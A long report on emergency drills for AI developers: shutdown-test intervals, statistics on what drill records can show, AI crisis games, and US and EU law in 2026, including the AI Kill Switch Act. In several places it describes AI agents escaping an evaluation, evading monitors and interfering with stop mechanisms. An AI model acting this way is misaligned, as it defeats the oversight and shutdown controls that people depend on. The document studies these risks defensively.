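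In Exercise Cygnus, Britain's three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic in 2016, officials found that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe outbreak. According to Peters in *Lloyd*, an article for a local-government magazine, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government kept the lessons secret from local authorities. An AI developer might also want to keep its drill findings secret, since a list of weaknesses in its shutdown procedure is sensitive. It can restrict access to the list, but the engineers making each repair need to see the relevant entry.

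The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) has a section on past exercises titled "A lack of action". The Inquiry recommends a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a public report within three months and an action plan listing who will take each step.

### What AI crisis games have found

Several organisations have run crisis games about AI, but these tested governments or mixed groups, not a developer's own response. The largest published set comes from RAND. Smith and colleagues ran their two-hour "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

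In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world. The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China if it had attacked, but needed its help with containment if an AI agent had gone rogue. They wanted to shut down selected systems rather than all of them, but doubted that the government could do so and found that it had no detailed plan.

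RAND's European branch later ran a different scenario with 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenario, in which criminals exploited FlowGPT, a fictional model from a government-funded developer. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

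The scenario closest to a company's emergency is in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). At a conference in Washington in April 2025, people from government, industry, universities and think tanks worked through ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier developer. But they played government departments and foreign powers. One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events.

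These games are evidence that exercises expose gaps, although the gaps players describe in discussion still need checking. They can't show that exercises improve a response, because none of the organisers reports bringing the same group back to see whether it did better. The most useful finding for a developer is that officials expect to depend on AI companies for technical information in a crisis. A company's tabletop could therefore include a call in which a government official asks whether the agents in an attack are the company's own.

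### The arithmetic of test intervals

One precedent for a drill calendar comes from NHS England, which requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop every year, and a major live exercise every three years, according to Skryabina and colleagues. The proposed calendar for AI developers also schedules cheaper exercises more often, but it calls for tabletops four times as often as NHS England does and live tests three times as often.

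Safety engineers have a simple way to reason about such intervals. They apply it to dormant safeguards, such as a fire pump or a stop mechanism, in which a fault stays hidden until somebody tests the device or needs it. The average chance that the safeguard is broken when an emergency begins is approximately:

chance broken ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault can appear at any time between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If a stop mechanism fails 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average, yearly testing leaves a 10 per cent chance that it is broken when needed. Quarterly testing reduces this to 2.5 per cent.

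A full response depends on many safeguards, including alerts, phone lists, credentials and backups. Suppose it needs 20, each with the same failure rate, and the company tests them all on the same day. They now have a combined failure rate of 4 a year, for which the approximation gives an impossible 200 per cent on a yearly schedule. The exact formula, with failure rate λ and interval T, is:

chance broken = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

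The table shows the results and how much AI ability would grow between tests if the length of task models can handle doubled every four months. The approximation gives 10 per cent for one safeguard tested yearly, and the exact figure is slightly lower.

| Test interval | One safeguard broken | At least one of 20 broken | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 9% | 75% | 8 times |
| Six months | 5% | 57% | 2.8 times |
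| Three months | 2.5% | 37% | 1.7 times |
| One month | 0.8% | 15% | 1.2 times |

These failure rates are illustrative, and a company won't know its own until it has held several drills. But the third column is a strong argument against relying on a single yearly test of everything. The company can test many of the 20 safeguards separately with little effort. It could phone the on-call executive at a random hour every month, or stop a few internal agents every week, and keep the yearly test for faults that appear only when engineers shut everything down at once.

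### Where the formula fails

The formula holds only if staff repair a fault as soon as they find it. If repairs take time, the company should add the repair time to half the interval before multiplying by the failure rate. With quarterly tests and three-month repairs, the stop mechanism is broken 7.5 per cent of the time. With half-yearly tests and repairs within a week, it is broken about 5.4 per cent of the time, so a company with a backlog of repairs would do better to clear it than to drill more often. If nobody ever repairs the fault, as with the Manchester duty officer, the interval makes no difference.

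Another assumption is that the test finds every fault. Tabletops can't find a broken credential system, however often a company holds them. Suppose that quarterly tabletops can find 60 per cent of the faults in a response, and that only the yearly live test finds the rest. If faults arise 0.2 times a year, the chance that one is present at any given time is 5.5 per cent. Going from quarterly to monthly tabletops lowers this by one percentage point, while adding a second live test each year lowers it by two. This is a good reason for a company to combine different kinds of drill and, if it already holds quarterly tabletops, to spend any extra money on live tests.

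The formula doesn't fit people well, because they forget gradually instead of switching from working to broken. A drill also trains the people it tests, unlike a pump test, which only measures the pump. The best argument for quarterly tabletops is therefore that they give people more practice. If each of the eight roles has a main holder and two deputies, the company has 24 people to train, eight per tabletop. Each person gets a turn every nine months with quarterly tabletops, or every three years with annual ones.

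The formula also assumes that the emergency and the fault are independent. This is reasonable for an accident such as a power cut, but not for a model that interferes with its own stop mechanism, because the safeguard would then fail just when staff needed it. Testing cooperative models more often doesn't reduce that risk. Reducing it requires a red team and a stop mechanism that the model can't reach.

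Rapid progress in AI affects the three drills differently. A stop mechanism doesn't wear out as models become more capable. But a scenario written for last year's agents may give players far more time than they would really have, and a test environment that contained last year's model may not contain this year's. The case for a short interval is strongest for the half-yearly red-team exercise, because if it were held yearly, models would be able to handle tasks eight times as long by the next one. Choosing six months over four or eight is still a judgement, and task length is only a rough guide to dangerous ability.

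### Drills after a change

Software faults tend to appear after changes, so a fixed date is a poor choice for some tests. Suppose a company rebuilds part of its infrastructure once a year, at no fixed time, and each rebuild has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the stop mechanism. If the company tests on the same date every year, a fault will go undiscovered for six months on average, so the mechanism will be broken 10 per cent of the time. If it tests a week after each rebuild instead, the mechanism will be broken about 0.4 per cent of the time, with the same number of tests.

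Chambers and colleagues note a lack of guidance on what should trigger an exercise, so developers have to write their own rules. An infrastructure change is the clearest trigger. Engineers should test the stop mechanism after any change to the systems that run models, grant access or restart failed jobs, and before agents resume work on those systems. They can limit the test to the layers the change affected.

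A new model is a harder case, because a developer may release several a year and train many more versions. A full exercise for each would use up the time staff need for repairs. A sensible rule might require a short drill when a model crosses a capability threshold, exceeds a forecast fixed in advance, or receives permissions that no earlier model had. The drill should come before the company uses the model widely in its own systems, where a dangerous model can do harm long before its release.

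After an incident, the company already has its findings and mainly needs to test the repairs. It should attack the repaired safeguard before restarting, as OpenAI did in October 2026 but not in July. Because staff may be exhausted, it should wait a month or so to hold a full tabletop, with people who weren't on duty during the incident.

Drills set off by these triggers should be held in addition to the scheduled ones, because an executive under pressure can always argue that a change was too small to count. A quarterly deadline is harder to dispute. A triggered drill should replace the next scheduled one only if it tested the same things.

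### Fatigue and false confidence

Frequent drills take attention away from other work. Four half-day tabletops with eight players and two evaluators take up only 20 person-days a year, but each one also creates repair work. If every tabletop leads to eight corrective actions and the company completes five per quarter, 12 will be unfinished after a year. At that point the planners should use the next date to retest old faults instead of looking for new ones. Staff are likely to tire of drills sooner if they report the same problem each quarter and nobody fixes it.

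A company can reduce disruption further by choosing simpler simulations. Exercise Socrates used the Emergo Train System, which doesn't attempt the realism of a live exercise. Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, found that such simulations can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, with similar time pressure and much less disruption. This supports using a replica to train staff, but not relying on one to find every fault in the real system.

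If the scenarios are too alike, players can also learn how to handle the drill rather than a real emergency, so planners vary the tabletop's sealed answer. *Crisis Exercises* cites a related criticism of British pandemic exercises, that they focused too much on the characteristics of a particular disease and made complacent assumptions about capacity. Planners can also vary the time of day and who is absent, and occasionally ask an outsider to write the scenario. They should still repeat one standard scenario every year or two, because scores from different scenarios don't show whether the company has improved.

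False confidence is the most serious of these risks. CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations* cites British government guidance warning that people may place false confidence in a written plan they have never exercised. Exercises can also create false confidence. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after pandemic tabletops in the Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85 per cent of participants agreed that they were better prepared. Nobody had tested whether they were. In Manchester, too, the people who had exercised felt better prepared but did not rate their performance significantly higher.

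A developer can check for overconfidence by asking players to write down predictions before each drill, such as how long it will take to revoke an agent's credentials. If the security lead predicts ten minutes and the yearly test takes three hours, the company learns how long revocation takes and that he underestimated it. If his predictions become more accurate over successive drills, the company has more reason to trust his estimates in a real emergency.

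## Drill records as evidence for regulators and boards

A developer that passes all four of its quarterly tabletops in a year has shown less than it may seem. Suppose that each drill is an independent trial and that the company has the same chance p of passing each one. It then passes four in a row with probability p^4. The lowest value of p that gives four passes at least 5 per cent of the time is:

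p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect year is therefore compatible with a company that would fail more than half of such drills.

| Drills passed without a failure | Lowest compatible success rate | Time needed with quarterly drills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Three months |
| 4 | 47% | One year |
| 12 | 78% | Three years |
| 29 | 90% | Just over seven years |
| 59 | 95% | Almost fifteen years |

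Waiting fifteen years for the last row is impractical, because the models, staff and containment plan would change many times and the early results would no longer apply. A single pass in the yearly shutdown test rules out almost nothing. Comparing companies doesn't help much either, because one could have a perfect year by chance. If twelve developers each had a 50 per cent chance of passing any drill, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one had a perfect year.

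A fault that staff find and repair is better evidence than a clean pass, because they observe it directly instead of inferring it from a small sample. If an observer logs in with a key that the security team thought it had revoked, the weakness certainly exists, and a second attempt after the repair shows whether it is gone. The list of faults also helps a reader judge how hard the drill was. A difficult drill that exposed six faults, all now repaired, is usually a better sign than a clean pass in a drill that might have been too easy to expose any.

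If two evaluators keep separate notes during a drill, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many faults they both missed. Suppose one lists eight faults, the other lists six, and four appear on both lists. The second evaluator noticed half of the first one's faults, so her six are probably about half of the total. That suggests 12 faults, of which the two have found ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. For drills, the estimate is usually too low, because both evaluators tend to notice the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones.

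### What the record should contain

The after-action report explains what happened and what the company will change. The drill record is the evidence behind it. A short fictional example, for a test on Heron, the agent in the quarterly tabletop, might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Engineers stop Heron's inference, running agents and credentials for real. No customer loses service. |
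| Fixed beforehand | The board secretary sealed the scenario and pass marks on 1 September. Only the control group knew the date. |
| Versions | Heron 4.2; containment plan 7; inference software of 9 October |
| Participants | Nine players, with a deputy in place of the executive; two observers, one from outside the company |
| Log, 14 October | 10:02 the deputy gives the order. 10:09 inference stops. 10:31 the security lead reports all credentials revoked. 11:16 an observer logs in to the release system with an old key. 12:40 the system refuses the key. |
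| Observer's note | The security lead reported success without trying any of the keys. |
| Departures from the plan | An engineer used her own printout because the online runbook wouldn't open without Heron. |
| Times, predicted and measured | Inference: 5 and 7 minutes. Credentials: 10 and 158 minutes. |
| Findings by severity | Critical: the credential list lacked a release key. Moderate: the runbook depends on Heron. |
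| Repairs | The head of security completes the credential list by 28 October. The head of infrastructure stores the runbook offline by 30 October. |
| Retest | 4 November: the system refused all 40 old keys within 12 minutes. Nobody has retested the runbook. |
| Not tested | Training runs, user access, outside copies |

The log matters most here because a summary based on the security lead's report would have given 29 minutes for the credentials, when the true figure was 158. The versions show when the result no longer applies. If the company installs new inference software in December, the seven-minute result will be for a system it no longer runs.

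Sealing the scenario and pass marks in advance stops anyone from changing them after seeing the results. The company should also number every planned drill and account for each one, including those it cancelled or stopped early. Otherwise it could run eight drills and show a regulator only the best four. Staff should store the record where no agent can alter it, add corrections without deleting the original entries, and give someone outside the company a digital fingerprint of the record on the day of the drill.

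### What boards and regulators need from it

Directors need about a page on the remaining risk, overdue repairs, and the decisions only they can make. They don't have time to read every drill log, and most couldn't interpret one.

In the Heron example, the remaining risk is that the company hasn't shown it can stop a training run or an outside copy, and that engineers might lack instructions in an emergency. The overdue item is the runbook, listed with its owner's name and the number of days since the deadline. The board might have to decide whether Heron may keep its access to the release system until the retest. The board should also reserve some decisions for itself in advance, such as whether to accept a critical fault for more than a month, exempt a large customer from the shutdown test, or weaken the containment plan.

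Someone independent of the engineers should prepare that page, but many companies may have nobody suitable. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives seven of twelve developers zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk is also zero. The grades measure what the companies have written down, so some may have such people without mentioning them. All twelve also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they will tolerate. Without a defined limit, directors who learn that credentials took 158 minutes to revoke can't tell whether that is acceptable.

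A regulator needs the raw evidence from a drill, because the company chooses what to put in its summary. It also needs to know who selected the scenario, who timed the response, and who paid them. And it needs measurements that are defined the same way at every company. OpenAI counts its 35-second stop from the decision to intervene. Another developer could start the clock at the first alert, or stop it when an engineer reports success, and its figure would not be comparable with OpenAI's. Regulators could define when each measurement starts and ends, and have every developer run one common scenario a year alongside its own. They would have to change the common scenario from time to time so that companies didn't just train for it.

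### Drills in safety cases and audits

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* distinguishes three arguments that developers typically use: that the model lacks dangerous capabilities, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had them, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

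Drills mainly support the argument about safeguards. Take the claim that the company would stop a misbehaving Heron before it did serious damage. The claim holds only if the monitor notices the misconduct, staff decide in time, and the stop works. Suppose that tests put the monitor at 90 per cent and the stop at 95 per cent, and that the only evidence about the decision is four passed tabletops. A cautious reviewer would use the lower limit of 47 per cent for the decision. If the three steps are independent, the chance that all of them work is:

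0.90 × 0.47 × 0.95 ≈ 0.40

The company may well be better than that, but it hasn't shown that it is. More tabletops would strengthen this safety case far more than a faster switch would.

A red-team exercise held every six months can refute the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but can only modestly support it. Drills with cooperative models can't show that the safeguards would hold against a model trying to defeat them, so the safety case also has to state this as an assumption.

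How far an outsider can rely on drill records depends on how the outsider checked them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the confidence an audit can provide. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the organisation as a whole. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

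These levels suggest how auditors might treat drills. At the first level, they could read the record and interview the people who wrote it. At the second, they could attend without choosing the scenario, take the logs directly from the company's systems, and question the engineers on duty. To approach the higher levels, they would have to choose the date and scenario, use their own instruments, and check that the company hadn't prepared a special version of the system for the drill. The last check is the hardest because an auditor who doesn't know every system the company runs can't be sure which one she is watching.

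Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Drill results could follow the same rule, although a finding about who has authority to give the order might stay valid until the company reorganised.

### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws for frontier developers appears to require a drill, but they require or encourage several things for which a drill record would be useful evidence.

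| Instrument | Status | Incident response plan | Deadline for incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | The published framework must cover response | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | The framework must cover response "in detail" | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | No |
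| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | On the same template as the other two states | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary; published in July 2025 | Part of the signatory's framework and incident process | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |

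California's law, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, requires a large developer to describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and to comply with what it has published. A company that promises yearly drills therefore has to hold them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* puts the fine for breaking such a promise at up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a single violation is unclear. This gives companies a legal incentive to leave drills out of their frameworks.

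Drill records are relevant to three other provisions of the California law. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A quarterly tabletop on an internal agent could contribute to that assessment. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that advertised a ten-minute shutdown would struggle to argue good faith if its own drill records showed 158 minutes. Finally, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so a published standard for drills would give every company a practice to adopt or justify not adopting.

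California's duty to report critical safety incidents is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the Heron tabletop, counsel could reasonably argue at 18:30 that the company had nothing to report yet under this law. The question would be harder if an agent unexpectedly evaded monitoring during a shutdown test, because the company had designed the test to see whether the agent would stop, not whether it would evade monitoring.

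The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same definitions but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, which can begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A timestamped log would show when that was, and drills give staff practice in keeping one. The final act dropped the outside audits that an earlier version of the bill required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. The department's cybersecurity rules already require banks and insurers to test their incident response plans at least once a year, which gives it a precedent if it wants to require the same of AI developers.

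Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, which sells software to governments, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. The auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so she would ask for drill records only if the developer has promised drills in it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which strengthens developers' incentive to promise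 little.

Signing the code of practice is one way for developers to demonstrate that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks to the AI Office. None of the code's ten safety and security commitments is specifically about emergency drills, but a signatory could submit drill records as evidence that its safeguards and allocation of responsibility work in practice. The outside evaluations in the code mostly concern the model, so they would not show how quickly the company's staff respond.

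Federal legislation may change this. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require risk plans, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations. As introduced, it would also displace the state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, is rewriting it to override only weaker state rules and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The White House accord that six technology executives signed in September provides for internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary.

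### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill closest to the yearly shutdown test is H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to issue rules within 90 days of enactment. The rules would require covered companies to maintain the ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would report covered incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them. CISA would also publish voluntary standards for shutdowns.

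After a covered incident, the department could order a company to use any of these measures. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would have to verify compliance through an audit, remote data, an inspection or another forensic review. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime.

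The bill doesn't require drills. It mandates verification only after an emergency order, so the first independent test of a company's switch could come during a real emergency. CISA could close much of this gap without an amendment, by interpreting the duty to "maintain" a capability as including regular tests or by putting drills in its voluntary standards. The bill also doesn't define "shut down". It mentions inference and user access, but not credentials, training runs or copies held by partners, so a company might satisfy the text while leaving half of the six layers running.

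The bill's treatment of faults could encourage companies to repair them quickly but discourage companies from looking for them. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, but a minor violation or technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that finds a broken stop mechanism in a drill and repairs it in three weeks could therefore avoid a penalty. If the repair took 90 days, the maximum penalty for that period would be $180 million. The 30-day period would never start for a company that didn't look for the fault. The bill partly offsets this by making good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure factors in setting the penalty. A regulator could go further by treating failure to test as a violation in itself.

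Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitor, and loss of control, but only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is sensible for drills, since companies would stop testing shutdown resistance if they had to report every positive result to the government as an incident. But the attack on Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in an internal evaluation, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that agents have left is arguably no longer controlled. However, "other structured testing" does not require a controlled environment, so a company could reasonably argue that it did not have to report such an attack.

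The bill could also miss that case because the agents at OpenAI used an unreleased model. It covers companies that offer a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. On a strict reading, even a newly released model would fall outside the bill until it had earned enough. The department could revise these definitions each year. If the bill excluded only test results that stay inside the test environment, it would protect drills and still cover an escape. California's wording is also better than the bill's because it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question.

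Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and on 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he will be part of the House Democratic leadership. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas could become law.

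### How nuclear plants and banks use drill results

American nuclear regulators already treat drill results as formal evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures the share of emergency classifications, notifications to the authorities, and recommendations for protecting the public that a plant's staff make accurately and on time. Staff generally have 15 minutes to classify an emergency and another 15 to notify the authorities. The measure covers both drills and real events over the past eight quarters, and a plant that falls below 90 per cent can expect closer supervision. A separate indicator tracks how many key staff have taken part in a drill over the same period.

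Counting decisions instead of whole drills produces far more data. The Heron tabletop has six scored decisions, so a company that holds it quarterly would have 24 results after one year and 48 after two. If every decision were correct, the lowest success rate compatible with the results would be 88 per cent after one year and 94 per cent after two, compared with 47 and 69 per cent when counting whole drills. These figures are somewhat too high, because a group that makes one good decision in a drill is more likely to make the next one. The nuclear indicator also relies on a standard scheme with four classes of emergency, so inspectors know the right answer. AI developers have no such scheme for incidents, so a regulator could score whether a decision was prompt but not whether it was correct.

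The commission's inspectors also observe a major exercise at each plant every two years. They especially judge whether the plant's own critique identifies the weaknesses they saw. The plant is expected to correct a crew's mistake, but it can receive a regulatory finding if its critique misses the mistake. This rule would suit AI drills well because it rewards a company for recording its failures, though it requires inspectors competent enough to notice those failures themselves. Almost all plants score above the performance indicator's 90 per cent threshold, so the indicator is better at identifying very poor plants than at distinguishing good ones from average ones.

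The EU's rules for banks are closer to the half-yearly red-team exercise. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, authorities select important financial institutions for threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate real attackers against live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a small control team at the bank knows about the test. Afterwards the bank gives the authority a summary of the findings and a plan to fix the problems.

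The authority then attests that the test met the legal requirements, and other authorities can recognise that attestation. It doesn't certify that the bank kept the attackers out, so a bank gains nothing officially from an easy test. Everyone expects a skilled team to get in somewhere. AI regulators could copy this by certifying that a drill was demanding and properly run, and supervising the repairs separately. The three-year interval would be too long for AI models, and testing a dangerous model on live systems would need much stricter limits.

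### Disclosure and candour

A frank drill record can hurt the company that wrote it. Plaintiffs' lawyers may obtain it after an accident and use it to show that the company knew about a fault. Under H.R. 9917, the government could subpoena it. The company can respond by having lawyers direct the drill, in the hope of keeping the findings privileged, or by recording as little as possible. Either response makes the record less useful to the engineers who have to fix the faults.

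Confidential reporting helps, but existing protections have gaps. California exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and certain employee reports from its public records law. A drill record sent by itself may not fit any of these categories, so a company would be safer including it in an internal-use assessment. H.R. 9917 would protect any nonpublic information that companies submit under it. Neither would stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy of the record.

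Another approach is to limit how others can use the findings. The proposed ROOT CAUSE Act would create a national board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could not regulate, and nobody would face liability based on its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Lawmakers could extend the idea to drills, but complete immunity would let a company record the same critical fault every year without ever repairing it. A company should therefore lose the protection for a fault if it misses the agreed repair deadline.

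Security is a better reason than embarrassment to keep drill records secret, because an intruder could exploit the weaknesses they describe. Later models could also be trained on published records, including details of how the company tries to stop them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. For drills, the public version could include the date, the type of test, the layers that staff stopped, the measured times, the number of faults at each level of severity, and how many are overdue. It could omit the mechanisms without hiding a poor result. California's law lets developers make security redactions to the documents they publish under it, but they must explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

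Companies may object that even the public version would punish honesty, because the developer with the hardest drills would report the most faults. This is a real problem if journalists rank companies by number of faults. It is smaller if regulators publish each drill's difficulty with its result, and if the headline figure is the share of serious faults repaired and retested on time.

If a pass brings a commercial or regulatory reward, managers have a reason to stage an easy drill. They can choose a familiar scenario, warn the staff, assign the best engineers, or test the one system they know works. If companies are rewarded for finding faults instead, staff can pad the list with trivial ones or leave an easy fault in place to discover during the drill. The best remedy is to have an outsider choose the scenario and date, rank the faults by severity, and carry out the retest. Whistleblower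 protection also helps, because an engineer who knows that managers rehearsed a supposedly unannounced drill may be the only person able to expose it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 extends this protection at frontier developers.

Outsiders who depend on the developer for their next contract may still choose easy scenarios. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and seek payment models that reduce their dependence on the companies they audit. A regulator could also assign auditors at random from an approved list. That works only if the list is long enough, but few people yet have the technical skill to judge a frontier model's shutdown and no recent ties to the companies that build such models.
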